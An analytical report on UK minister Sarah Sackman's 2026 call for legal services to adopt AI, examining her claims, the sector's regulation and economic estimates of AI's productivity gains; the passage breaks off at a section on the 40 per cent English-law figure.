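# The UK justice minister's case that legal services must embrace AI

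## What the minister said and the sector she was addressing

On 15 September 2026 Sarah Sackman, the UK minister for courts and legal services, used an article in the London business newspaper City AM to urge lawyers to take up artificial intelligence (AI). Sackman (2026), in *Justice minister*, expects the economic gains from AI to go to countries whose firms are confident enough to use it, invest in it and organise their work around it, not simply to the countries that develop the most powerful technology. In its headline, City AM applied her argument to legal services, which it said must embrace AI.

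Legal services are the advice, drafting, representation and related work that solicitors, barristers, conveyancers and other providers sell, whether or not a regulator supervises them. Sackman is responsible for the legal system of England and Wales, which is separate from those of Scotland and Northern Ireland. "English law" is shorthand for the law of England and Wales. Companies with no tie to either place often choose it to govern their contracts because they trust its rules and the courts that apply them. This is why a justice minister can talk about law as an export.

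### The argument in City AM

Sackman, a barrister by training, opens by recalling that when she started out 20 years ago, case papers still arrived in bundles tied with pink ribbon. Digital platforms have since replaced them, and she writes that throughout this change the legal sector remained the wider economy's firmest foundation, with lawyers behind every investment and contract. She puts the sector's contribution at over £40bn a year, linking to a market report from the consultancy Strategy&, and states that English law governs 40 per cent of cross-border transactions and underpins trillions of pounds of global business. She says the public also stands to gain from faster justice and from new services such as "AI mediation", in which software would help two sides settle a dispute.

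She argues that Britain cannot take its pre-eminence for granted, and that keeping it requires a clear view of both the potential and the risk of new technology, along with a plan for what businesses need. As evidence that rivals are adopting AI, she cites Singapore, where she had spent part of the previous week as a guest of the government at what she calls Asia's largest lawtech conference. (Lawtech is technology, now mostly AI, for legal work or for people with legal problems.) She says three quarters of Singaporean lawyers now have access to generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, and can use it to research cases, cut bureaucracy and work through complex legal questions faster.

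Two points in Sackman's argument are weaker than they look. One is that her thesis is about the use of AI, while her Singapore figure measures access to it. A lawyer whose firm has bought a licence has access to an AI tool, but the adoption that matters for an economy is regular use of the tool in the firm's work. The figure could therefore be correct and still be weak evidence of whether Singapore is pulling ahead.

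The other is the link between English law and English lawyers. A firm in Singapore can draft a contract under English law, and a London firm can work on a deal governed by New York law. Britain could therefore lose its lead in legal work, its lead in the use of English law, or both. If AI makes Singaporean firms faster and cheaper, clients may move work away from London, which would hurt British firms without reducing the use of English law. English law loses ground only if the parties also start choosing another law for their contracts. The case for adoption in City AM mostly concerns the risk to firms, while the 40 per cent figure measures the standing of English law.

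Her Singaporean hosts were also more guarded than her description of them as "embracing innovation" suggests. Murali Pillai, a senior minister of state for law, opened the conference on 9 September and greeted Sackman by name among the guests. In his address, *From Foundation to Frontier*, Pillai (2026) urged the profession to take up technology, spend money on it and teach staff to use it well, but he warned lawyers not to rush "helter-skelter" into it for fear of seeming old-fashioned. He also said that if young lawyers develop sound judgment by reading whole cases and writing their own arguments, they should do that work by hand, even where a machine would do it better and faster. This qualifies the idea that the quickest adopter wins, since a firm that follows his advice gives up some speed now to have competent senior lawyers later.

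### The speech to City lawyers

On the day the article appeared, Sackman also spoke at a conference of the City of London Law Society, a body for solicitors in London's financial district. Rose (2026) reported the speech for the legal news site Legal Futures in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*. Sackman told the audience that their work was "mission critical" to the government's growth plans, and described AI as both a huge opportunity and "a risk factor" for England and Wales. "I think we have no choice but to embrace the opportunities," she said, adding that the firms in the room would already be doing so.

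The risk she described was more to English law than to the firms. She said the government had to make sure that the big legal technology platforms were "not defaulting to local law and the law of our competitors". For example, a company lawyer in Dubai might ask a drafting tool for a supply contract without specifying which country's law should govern it. The tool would have to choose one, and if its templates and training text came mostly from American practice, it might well name New York law, which a busy lawyer might leave in. Over thousands of contracts, English law would lose business without anyone having decided against it. Rose's report names no platform that behaves this way, so for now the risk is plausible but not documented there.

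It explains how AI could affect the choice of law itself, a link the City AM article leaves vague. But it is hard to square with the article's thesis. Whoever builds a platform sets its defaults. If the defaults of drafting tools help decide which law the world's contracts use, it matters a good deal which companies develop the technology and where they are, and British lawyers cannot fix the problem simply by using foreign tools with more confidence. Sackman's wording allows for this, since she says the prize won't "simply" go to the developers, though in the speech she asked only for a level playing field for English law, or at the very least a chance to market it.

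She gave the government three tasks. The first was to keep the regulatory framework up to date, and her example was the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a two-clause statute under which digital assets can count as property. The Act is a fair example of English law adapting quickly to a new kind of asset, but it concerns things like crypto-tokens and has no bearing on how lawyers may use AI. The second task was to provide "the conditions for responsible innovation", and here she pointed to the AI Growth Lab for legal services, a regulatory sandbox in which firms test new products under supervision before selling them. The third was to spread the benefits of innovation through the whole justice system.

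She spent longest on the last of these. She feared a two-tier system, in which a litigator from a leading firm prepares a case with the newest AI and then walks into a court "stuck in the analogue age". A firm that halves its preparation time does little for its client if the hearing is still a year away. The speed of the courts also matters to foreign companies when they choose English law and English judges to settle their disputes. Sackman told the conference that the Ministry of Justice was already adopting transcription tools and tools that summarise cases for judges. She also asked whether AI could direct people to the right resources and to "sources of human legal advice".

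The minister was concerned about the state of the courts before she made the case for AI. In a 2025 interview with the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, she described the civil and family court near her constituency office in Barnet, north London, which had closed for repair. She called it a symbol of neglect under earlier Conservative governments. Her constituents were travelling miles and waiting longer for hearings.

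### Her office and her earlier statements

Sackman joined the Bar in 2008 and practised at two London sets of chambers, mainly in public, election, planning, environment and rating law, according to her official biography, *Minister of State*. She entered Parliament in July 2024 as the Labour member for Finchley and Golders Green and within days became Solicitor General, the government's deputy chief legal adviser. She moved to the Ministry of Justice on 2 December 2024. *Minister of State for Courts and Legal Services* lists legal services among her many responsibilities there, which include criminal courts policy, legal aid, civil justice and the administration of the courts. Earlier in her time at the ministry, she led its part in the government's economic growth mission, which helps to explain why she writes about economic benefits as a courts minister.

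Sackman has served under three justice secretaries, each of whom was also Lord Chancellor. Shabana Mahmood led the ministry when Sackman arrived (Global Legal Post, *Former Hausfeld partner Lucy Rigby appointed solicitor-general as Sackman shifts to justice*) and still led it in May 2025. By that autumn, David Lammy had replaced Mahmood in a reshuffle (Legal Futures, *Two more lawyers join Lammy at Ministry of Justice in reshuffle*). Lammy left the cabinet on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister (Bell-Cross, 2026, *Sir Keir Starmer’s attorney general Lord Hermer out*). Burnham kept Sackman in her post, and she wrote in a caption at the time that she looked forward to working with the new Lord Chancellor, Alex Norris (Today's Family Lawyer, *Sarah Sackman pledges to enhance legal aid in retained ministerial role*). She told the City lawyers that the government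 would launch its strategy for the sector at a summit in December, where she and Norris are both listed as speakers (UK Government, *The Global Business and Law Summit*).

Her position has therefore outlasted two changes of boss, though its emphasis has shifted a little. In the Law Gazette in May 2025, Sackman argued that growth needs stability, which comes from the rule of law, and a culture of innovation, which comes from applying technology to current problems. She said legal services, which she then valued at over £37bn a year, were critical to both. As examples, she said AI could transcribe court proceedings in real time at a fraction of the usual cost, and other tools could shorten disclosure, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over its relevant documents, sometimes millions of them. Software could also turn a very complex contract into an infographic or predict the outcome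 of a small money claim.

That article focused on British start-ups. Sackman had just taken a group of lawtech leaders to Chicago, where young companies pitched their products to American investors. She named three of them, Avokka, Definely and GenieAI, and noted that the government was putting £1.5m that year into LawtechUK, a programme that supports such firms. She said the government's challenge was to nurture this talent, keep it in the UK and share the benefits with small businesses as well as large ones. Sixteen months later, Sackman emphasised the users of technology more than its makers. The two positions are compatible but suggest different policies, since money for start-ups does not by itself lead a small-town solicitor to change how the office works.

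In November 2025, she told the International Bar Association's conference in Toronto that the government must begin to consider how and when AI should make court decisions, the Law Gazette reported. She thought AI decisions might become the norm in perhaps ten years, though not within the current parliament. She saw no reason why AI should not help to draft contracts or research legal questions, and said it might one day calculate damages more accurately than a judge. On whether machines could adjudicate, she answered "Technically yes", but what mattered to her was "whether they should and what we might lose if they do". She asked what would happen to the evolution of law if machines made the decisions, and which kinds of decision should stay with human beings.

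The question about evolution is especially serious for English law, a common law system in which judges develop the rules case by case and later courts follow the reasoning of earlier ones. A machine that predicted what past judges would have done could settle a dispute accurately without adding anything to the law. Sackman said that neither she nor the government had all the answers, but that she was raising the matter early because otherwise "we will be overtaken by events". The City AM article applies much the same reasoning to competition between countries. In Toronto she was already sure that AI should help with drafting and research, but she left the question of judging open, and neither the article nor the reported speech of September 2026 returns to it.

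### Who does legal work, and who regulates it

The sector Sackman was addressing consists of several occupations with separate regulators. Solicitors are the lawyers most people and companies meet first. They advise clients, draft contracts and wills, handle the purchase of homes and businesses, and prepare lawsuits. Most work in firms, which range from one-person practices to international partnerships with thousands of lawyers, and many others work inside companies and public bodies. Barristers specialise in arguing cases in court and giving opinions on difficult points of law. They are mostly self-employed, share premises and staff in groups called chambers, and usually receive their work from solicitors. Conveyancers handle the legal work of transferring property, mainly houses and flats. Some are solicitors, and others are licensed conveyancers, who have a narrower qualification.

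Only part of this work is closed to outsiders. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities to people and firms that hold an authorisation:

- speaking for a client in court (the "right of audience");
- conducting litigation, which includes starting a claim and taking the formal steps in it;
- preparing certain formal documents, chiefly those that transfer land;
- preparing the papers for probate, the process that gives someone authority to deal with a dead person's estate;
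- the work of notaries, who certify documents, often for use abroad;
- administering oaths.

The list does not include ordinary legal advice or the drafting of most contracts. Apart from a few fields with their own rules, such as immigration, anyone in England and Wales may sell these services, including a company whose product is a chatbot, as long as they do not pose as a solicitor or barrister. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the government cited four lawtech companies as examples of AI improving access to justice, three of which were unregulated. Much of the adoption Sackman hopes for could therefore happen outside the regulated profession. Customers of unregulated businesses are protected by general consumer law, but they lack the compulsory insurance and professional discipline that come with using a solicitor.

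Within the regulated part of the sector, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) supervises solicitors and their firms, the Bar Standards Board barristers, and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers licensed conveyancers. Smaller regulators cover notaries, patent attorneys and other branches. The Legal Services Board (LSB) oversees all these regulators, approving changes to their rules and checking their performance. The Law Society and the Bar Council are easy to confuse with the regulators, but they represent solicitors and barristers respectively, much as trade associations would.

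A minister has limited power over this structure. The Lord Chancellor appoints the members of the LSB, and Parliament can change the Act, but the regulators write their own professional rules and Sackman cannot order a law firm to buy software. "Must embrace" is therefore an appeal. The law also authorises only people and firms to do reserved work, so when AI contributes to that work, a person or firm that could lose its licence is responsible for the result.

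### What generative AI does in legal work

McClory (2026), in *LawTech, Tech Law and What's Next*, a presentation for an SRA event, lists the main uses as reviewing and summarising documents, legal research, applications that clients use directly, and advice through online portals. Most of these products rely on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time.

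In document review, for example, a buyer might want to know which of a company's 2,000 contracts will lapse if the company changes hands. The software splits the contracts into passages, searches for those that look relevant, and passes them to the model. The model uses them to write an answer, ideally with a pointer to each clause, and a lawyer checks it against the documents. Research works similarly, with statutes and judgments in place of contracts. For drafting, the lawyer supplies instructions and perhaps a standard form, and the model writes a first version for the lawyer to correct.

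The main weakness comes from the same mechanism. A language model produces text that fits its context, but that text can still be false. If the search misses the right judgment, or no such judgment exists, the model may invent a case with a convincing name, date and citation. False output that a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination. Pillai told the Singapore conference that courts around the world, including his own country's, had already received filings with invented cases that nobody had checked. An invented case is easy to catch by searching a law database, but a subtly wrong summary of a real case takes longer to catch because somebody has to read the judgment. The net time AI saves a lawyer is the time it cuts from the first draft minus the time this checking adds.

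### How the profession responded

Neither the Law Society nor the Bar Council appears to have published a reply to the City AM article. In the months before and after it, solicitors' bodies wrote mainly about how to use AI safely.

The Law Society's *Legal tech and AI in practice*, from March 2026, also discusses confidence, Sackman's key word. In it, the policy adviser Mia Leslie explained that the Society had written a guide to buying technology because members asked for help. Sole practitioners and solicitors in small firms often have no dedicated technology team, she said, and have to deal with a daunting market on top of their daily work. Leslie wants to build members' confidence too, but she means the ability to assess a product, question its supplier and decide what the firm needs. A solicitor with that ability will sometimes decide not to buy, whereas Sackman's version, the confidence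 to use AI and invest in it, assumes a decision in favour.

The SRA issued new guidance on AI in August 2026, three weeks before the article. Cox (2026), in *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*, gathered responses from lawyers who specialise in the field. The complaint in the headline was that the regulator had been slow. In October the Law Society warned that solicitors remain accountable when they use AI and must maintain their own competence, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. Pillai had made the same point in Singapore, saying that AI tools can assist lawyers but the lawyers remain responsible.

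The Society also advised that month that firms may in some situations need a client's consent before they use AI, and that those charging by time should not bill for the hours a task would have taken without it (Rose, 2026, in *Law Society*). The billing advice affects who receives the benefits that Sackman describes. If a firm that charges by the hour uses AI to finish a five-hour job in one, it can bill for only one hour, and the client gains straight away. The firm gains only if it wins more work or changes how it charges, for instance by moving to fixed fees. Until then, the advice gives it a reason to hesitate over using AI.

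## Economic theory on whether AI's gains go to the countries that use it

Economists would recognise Sackman's claim about the prize as a claim about general-purpose technologies. These are technologies, such as electricity or the computer, that many industries can use and that keep improving. They bring their full benefit only after those industries reorganise around them. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, thinks AI is likely to be the next one. If so, most of the gain should arise in the industries that use AI, because there are far more of them than AI companies. But the gain may not stay in those industries, or even in their country.

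### Ding's argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gave the fullest recent version of the argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, whoever invented it. An older school of thought held instead that countries pull ahead by dominating "leading sectors", the new and fast-growing industries of their day. Ding puts most weight on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give a country many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Examples include night lectures at mechanics' institutes during Britain's industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age.

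Japan is the case closest to legal work because it concerns services. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors, so the older theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s, while Japan's service industries changed too little.

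Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. One reviewer, David Kang, objected that Japan was never likely to catch up, because its population was about a third of America's. He also blamed three decades without serious economic reform. Ding answered that the population was nearer half, and that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output at 71 per cent. This answers the objection about size fairly well, but the one about reform less well, because a country that avoids reform will probably also be slow to computerise its offices, and a single case is not enough to separate the two causes. Ding's book also includes a statistical comparison across a wider group of countries.

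Even if Ding is right about Japan, his theory fits Sackman's argument only loosely, because it concerns the whole economies of great powers. He ranks countries by a mixture of size and efficiency, so a small rich state like Singapore would not count as one however well its lawyers used AI. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and it is also home to leading developers, so his view of the present contest does not set countries that use AI against countries that invent it. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding described his question as narrow. He was asking how technology helped Britain to lead, if technology drove its rise, and did not claim to explain that rise in full.

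Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, asked whether relying on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks for a country that adopts technology from elsewhere. This problem matters more for Britain. Sackman worries about drafting tools that default to another country's law, which would be a bottleneck of this kind.

Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) offer more direct support in *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper. They expect most of the gains from AI to come from the sectors that use it, as happened with computers and the internet. They add that the UK gained more from that earlier wave than most European countries did. With AI, the UK had no obvious head start in mid-2025, when about 34 per cent of its businesses used the technology, against 36 per cent in the United States and an EU average of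 37 per cent. One survey that also covered the United States, Germany and Australia found British firms below average in using language models to generate text, the use closest to a lawyer's work.

### Why the gains come late

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to spend money before it saves any. Suppose a law firm takes 20 lawyers off client work for a month to rewrite its standard contracts, test the software and agree who checks what. Statisticians record the lawyers' hours as labour but mostly don't count the improvement in the firm's organisation as output, because nobody buys it, so measured productivity falls. Some years later, the firm produces contracts faster, and its productivity appears to rise by more than it really has because the earlier investment was not recorded. A graph of measured productivity over time therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape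 of a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* and applied the model to American data. They estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level once they counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. This investment covers new processes, products, business models and staff skills, and it usually costs more than the software licence.

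The J-curve is a good reason not to expect much from AI in this year's statistics. In *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*, Bruce (2026) quoted the Bank of England's governor as calling the arrival of AI's gains in the productivity numbers "an open question". Moore's *Gains From AI Productivity Boost To Vary Widely*, published by the financial news service MNI in June 2026, reported that output per hour could even fall in parts of the British economy over the next few years.

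But the theory can also be used to excuse almost any disappointing result. Productivity figures would be flat early in a J-curve, and they would also be flat if AI did little for productivity. To tell the two apart, one has to look at what firms are doing. If they are retraining staff and redesigning their work, later gains are at least plausible. If they have only bought licences, they have made no hidden investment that could produce gains later. This makes the gap between access and adoption in Sackman's Singapore figure more serious than it first looks, because a firm that only has access to AI hasn't started the J-curve.

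### What confidence has to do with it

Firms can have sound economic reasons to want confidence before they reorganise. They cannot recover much of what they spend on reorganising, so uncertainty can make it sensible to wait even when the investment looks good on average.

In an invented example, a conveyancing firm could spend £1m rebuilding its work around AI. There is an even chance that the change will be worth £1.6m, and an even chance that it will be worth only £0.6m because the firm's insurer or regulator requires a solicitor to redo every step. On average the project is worth £1.1m, a profit of £100,000. If the firm waits a year and learns the outcome first, it can invest only in the good case, for a profit of £600,000 half the time, or £300,000 on average. By the standard logic of investment economics, the firm should wait unless the year's delay costs more than £200,000. A clear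 rule published today would remove the reason to wait, even if the technology stayed the same.

A law firm may doubt an AI tool because it does not know who pays if a summary misses a clause and the client loses money, what checks its regulator will later say it should have made, or how often the tool is wrong on the firm's own type of work. Ministers, regulators and insurers can help clarify liability and rules, but only testing can show how well the tool performs. A firm that tests a tool and finds it poor is right to lose confidence in it.

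In Bellon and colleagues' model, uncertainty about regulation leaves the price of AI unchanged but narrows the range of tasks for which firms are willing to use it. They assume that this uncertainty holds back 20 per cent of potential adoption on average, a figure taken from a survey of executives by the accountancy firm PwC. They place legal practitioners among the occupations with both the greatest potential for AI and the greatest uncertainty. They estimate that removing half of the constraint would raise UK output after ten years by 1.7 percentage points, on top of the 8 per cent they already expect from AI. They leave the other half in place because it represents requirements worth keeping, such as a qualified professional's responsibility for legal decisions.

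That is a large effect, though it depends heavily on the assumed 20 per cent. According to the same paper, regulation is never the main barrier in surveys of British business, where shortages of skills and finance tend to rank higher. Improving skills would do nearly as much as clearer rules in the model, where halving the extra pay that AI specialists command adds about 1.6 points. Confidence is therefore one constraint among several, though probably a bigger one for lawyers than for most.

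### A first estimate of the prize

A simple formula gives a sense of how much money is at stake in legal services:

**gain as a share of GDP ≈ the sector's share of value added × the share of its tasks affected × the cost saving on those tasks**

Value added is what a sector earns minus what it buys from other industries. The formula comes from a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises national output roughly in proportion to that part's weight. The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to the tasks that AI can do. In their work on the major economies for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) adapted his method to sectors.

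Suppose that the £40bn Sackman takes from the consultancy Strategy& is all value added, that AI affects 40 per cent of legal tasks, and that it cuts the cost of those tasks by 25 per cent. Both percentages are assumptions for illustration. The gain is then

£40bn × 0.40 × 0.25 = £4bn.

The government's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), puts debt interest at £109bn, or 3.5 per cent of GDP, in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). That implies a GDP of about £3.1tn, so legal services make up 1.3 per cent of GDP and the gain is 0.13 per cent of GDP.

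This is a one-off rise in the level of output. The country would produce £4bn more every year than it otherwise would, but growth would be faster only while firms were making the change. If the change took ten years, growth would be about a hundredth of a percentage point a year higher over that period. The OBR expects the economy to grow by around 1.5 per cent a year on average, so the whole gain equals about one month of growth.

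The £4bn estimate changes in proportion to its assumptions. With 60 per cent of tasks and a saving of 50 per cent, it rises to £12bn. If time spent checking the output cuts the saving from 25 per cent to 15 per cent, it falls to £2.4bn. The formula also assumes that lawyers use the time they save productively, and it leaves out work that nobody buys today, such as advice for people who can't afford a lawyer. That omission could be important, and it means the gain could exceed £4bn.

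### What spillovers would need to look like

Sackman's larger hope is that better legal services will help every other business, because lawyers are involved in "every investment, every contract". For the total gain to reach £40bn, ten times the first estimate, other industries would have to gain £36bn a year, or about 1.2 per cent of everything they produce.

Cheaper legal bills do not count towards that sum. If a builder pays her solicitor £1,000 less because AI did part of the work, the £4bn already includes that saving. A spillover is an extra gain, such as a building that goes up earlier because the contract was ready, or an unpaid invoice that a small company now pursues when it would once have written it off.

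Speed alone would contribute little towards the £36bn. Suppose AI lets £100bn of deals a year complete one month sooner, and the money in them earns 6 per cent a year. The extra month is worth £0.5bn. A gain of £36bn would require £7.2tn of deals a year to complete a month sooner, which is more than twice the UK's annual GDP. English law governs business on roughly that scale, if Sackman's "trillions of pounds" is right, but when both parties are abroad, most of the benefit of a quicker deal stays abroad with them. Faster drafting also helps only when lawyers are the cause of the delay. If a deal is waiting for a lender, a planning authority or a court date, finishing the drafting sooner just means a longer wait at the next stage.

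So the gains would be much larger only if legal cost or delay is preventing a good deal of worthwhile activity inside the UK, and AI in law firms would remove that obstacle. That may be true in places, and small companies that never enforce their contracts seem the most promising example. A tenfold multiple for the whole sector looks hard to reach.

### Estimates for the whole economy

The best-known use of the method behind the formula is now mainly of historical interest. In an April 2024 draft of *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by a total of 0.71 per cent over ten years. He cut the estimate to below 0.55 per cent to allow for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. In these tasks, which include much legal judgment, the right decision depends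 on context and there is no objective measure of success.

Critics thought this far too low. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, considered 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* contrasted his estimate with the many forecasts of immense effects on growth, some by other academic economists. Later in 2024 the OECD's *Assessing the macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief) used a related method and estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP a year. Acemoglu's estimate also relies on an average saving of 27 per cent per task, which came from experiments published in 2023 on models far less capable than those of 2026.

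Later estimates for the UK are mostly much higher, though they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Output per worker or hour (labour productivity) | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| OBR, November 2025, reported by Bloomberg | Productivity growth | Up to 0.8 points within ten years |
| BCG, for 2026 to 2036 | Labour productivity | 0.3 to 0.8 points a year |
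| Bellon and colleagues, July 2026 | TFP | 1.4 per cent in total over ten years |
| Bellon and colleagues, July 2026 | Total output | 8 per cent in total over ten years |

The OECD range is wide because it covers slow, medium and fast adoption. This lends some support to Sackman's thesis, since the speed at which businesses take up AI makes a big difference to the result. However, the most optimistic scenario also assumes more capable AI, according to the passage of the OECD report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), so some of the extra gain depends on AI developers. For comparison, labour productivity in the G7 economies grew by only 0.6 per cent a year between 2014 and 2023.

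Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR expected most of the effect in the second half of the decade and considered it highly uncertain. In October 2026 the OBR left its medium-term forecast for TFP growth unchanged from March. It also calculated that if productivity grew half a point faster than forecast, government borrowing could be £50bn lower, which helps explain why ministers are so keen.

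BCG's *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology* separates firms that use off-the-shelf tools from firms that build AI into the way they work, and attributes an additional gain to the second group. BCG sells advice to companies making that change, so it has an interest in finding a gain, but its range of estimates is below the OECD's.

Greater efficiency accounts for only 1.4 percentage points of the IMF's 8 per cent output figure. Most of the rest comes from firms buying more computing and other capital once AI makes that worthwhile. Bellon and colleagues acknowledge that where firms buy these services from foreign providers, the output figure may overstate what the UK gains. They also reuse Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving, so their baseline may understate what current models can do. They found estimates in the literature ranging from less than 1 per cent to 35 per cent over a decade,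 so it would be unwise to rely on any single number.

The worked example for law is generous compared with these figures. In it, AI makes the sector 10 per cent more efficient (40 per cent of tasks times a 25 per cent saving), about seven times the IMF's average for the economy. The total is still small because the legal sector is small.

### Who keeps the gains

None of these estimates settles who ends up with the money, and an adopting country could in principle keep rather little of it.

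AI developers can take a share of the gains through the prices they charge. If software lets a firm do £100 of work for £75, a developer with no competitors could charge almost £25 for it, leaving the firm with almost no gain from adopting AI. When the developer is foreign, its fee is also an import, which reduces the value added in Britain. If foreign developers took 40 per cent of the £4bn, £2.4bn would be left. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a 2025 review that draws on OECD work, lists market concentration among the risks to the gains.

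Competition limits what AI developers can charge for routine work. Bellon and colleagues cite evidence that the cost of using AI models has been falling by roughly 90 per cent a year, and that freely available models come within 2 per cent of the leading ones on routine benchmarks. A developer that overcharges for sorting documents will therefore lose the business. Competition is weaker for harder work. Bellon and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a well-known open model, scored only about 74 per cent of the leading level on a more demanding index. They are also unsure how much of the fall in costs will reach customers, because developers have huge investments to recover, and they warn that even moderate disruption to Britain's access to foreign models could cause large losses of output. Some developers now sell legal products too, so they can reach clients without going through a law firm.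 Sackman is probably right that the gains won't go only to the countries that build AI, but those countries can expect a decent share, and a larger one for work that requires the best model.

Clients also stand to gain. Once several firms have the same tools, competition brings fees down towards the new, lower cost of the work. The Law Society's advice against billing for hours that AI has saved also puts downward pressure on fees. A firm that adopts early may enjoy better margins until its rivals catch up, after which it needs the tools just to stay in business.

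Lower legal fees reduce partners' profits but not the national gain, provided the clients are British. A manufacturer in Leeds that spends less on contracts has more to spend on machines, and GDP rises by the same amount whichever business records the gain. Much of the gain from AI may go to the customers of the businesses that use it, rather than to the businesses themselves. A justice minister has good reason to want that outcome, even if the City firms in her audience do not. But it gives firms less incentive to adopt AI than the national benefit would justify, which is an argument for the government to do more than encourage them.

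Lower fees for foreign clients, however, reduce Britain's export income unless those clients buy more legal work. If AI cuts the price of a piece of work by 25 per cent, British lawyers must sell a third more of it abroad to earn the same amount. That might happen with routine contracts, since companies skip legal work that costs too much. It seems unlikely with billion-pound arbitrations, because companies do not start more disputes when lawyers become cheaper. A country can therefore lose income when something it is good at exporting becomes cheaper, even if its producers have become more efficient.

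The stronger of two answers to this is that British firms cannot keep prices up by avoiding AI. If lawyers in New York and Singapore cut their fees, a London firm that avoids AI loses the client as well as the margin, whereas one that uses it keeps some of the work at the lower price. A firm that uses AI can also move towards work that stays scarce, such as judgment in a difficult negotiation or advocacy before a tribunal, where fees may hold up or even rise as routine work gets cheaper. The weaker answer is that cheaper services will win work from rival centres. That holds only while the rivals are slower to adopt AI, and Sackman's point about Singapore is that they aren't. On the stronger answer, the case for adopting AI in export work is largely defensive, and the return should be measured against the income Britain would otherwise lose, which could be substantial even if total export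 earnings never grow.

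## Official figures and surveys on legal services and AI use

Sackman's £40bn figure for legal services is probably revenue, which is larger than value added. The estimate that AI could add about £4bn a year to the sector treated it as value added, because the formula needs value added. Sackman links to Strategy&'s *UK Legal Services Market Report* (2025), which gives £40bn as the "market size" in 2024 and cites the consultancy's own analysis. Strategy&, part of PwC, explains the market's growth by the volume of work and the prices lawyers charge, so it seems to be estimating what clients pay.

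### What the £40bn measures

The £37bn that Sackman used in 2025 is the Office for National Statistics (ONS) figure for the value added by legal services in 2023. She repeated it in her foreword to *The benefits of an open and competitive legal economy* (2025), a study by the consultancy Hook Tangaza for the Ministry of Justice. She changed both the year and the measure when she moved from £37bn to £40bn, so the increase doesn't mean that legal services grew by £3bn. On the same measure as the £37bn, the figure for 2024 is £38bn, or 1.5 per cent of the economy, according to *UK legal services 2025* (2025) by TheCityUK, the industry body for financial and related professional services.

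Estimates of the size of legal services depend far more on the definition used than on a year's growth. The ONS counts lawyers who work for a bank or a supermarket under banking or retail, not law. On that basis, legal services contributed £22.2bn in 2018, according to TheCityUK's *Legal excellence, internationally renowned* (2020). The accountancy firm KPMG included in-house lawyers and estimated £39.8bn for the same year, a figure Hyde (2021) quotes in *Law and the open economy*. About 133,000 of the 358,000 people in KPMG's count worked outside the legal sector.

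| Amount | Year | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| £22.2bn | 2018 | Value added, without in-house lawyers | TheCityUK, 2020 edition |
| £39.8bn | 2018 | Value added, with in-house lawyers | Hyde, from KPMG |
| £37bn | 2023 | Value added, without in-house lawyers | Hook Tangaza |
| £38bn | 2024 | Value added, without in-house lawyers | TheCityUK, 2025 edition |
| £40bn | 2024 | "Market size", probably revenue | Strategy& |
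| £52.3bn | 2024 | Revenue | TheCityUK, 2025 edition |

If Strategy& is measuring revenue, its total is well below the official one, so it must define the market more narrowly than the ONS does. This has little effect on the estimated gain. Using £38bn in the formula lowers it from £4bn to £3.8bn, a smaller change than any of the other assumptions could produce. All of these figures also cover the whole UK, while Sackman's legal system covers only England and Wales. Hook Tangaza put value added in 2022 at £1.6bn in Scotland and £1bn in Northern Ireland, so excluding them would make only a modest difference.

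How official figures classify in-house lawyers could matter much more as AI spreads. A month after Sackman's article, Harris-Davison (2026) reported in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* that companies are increasingly using their own legal teams and AI tools for work they might have sent to law firms. If a supermarket used to pay a City firm £1m a year to review supply contracts and its own lawyers now do the job with AI, the official value added of legal services falls and that of retail rises. Successful adoption could therefore appear in the statistics as a shrinking legal sector, which would mislead a minister who judged progress by the £38bn figure.

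Sackman also calls English law "perhaps Britain's greatest export". Legal services are a successful export, but a fairly small one by value. TheCityUK puts gross exports in 2024 at £10.1bn, the highest on record, and the trade surplus at £8.9bn. Hook Tangaza calculates that legal services make up 2 to 2.5 per cent of the UK's exports of business services. Exports equal roughly a fifth of the sector's revenue, so British clients pay for most of the work and would receive most of the benefit if AI made it cheaper.

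### Where the 40 per cent comes from

Sackman gives no source for her statement that English law governs 40 per cent of cross-border transactions. People have cited the same number for years, but for different things.

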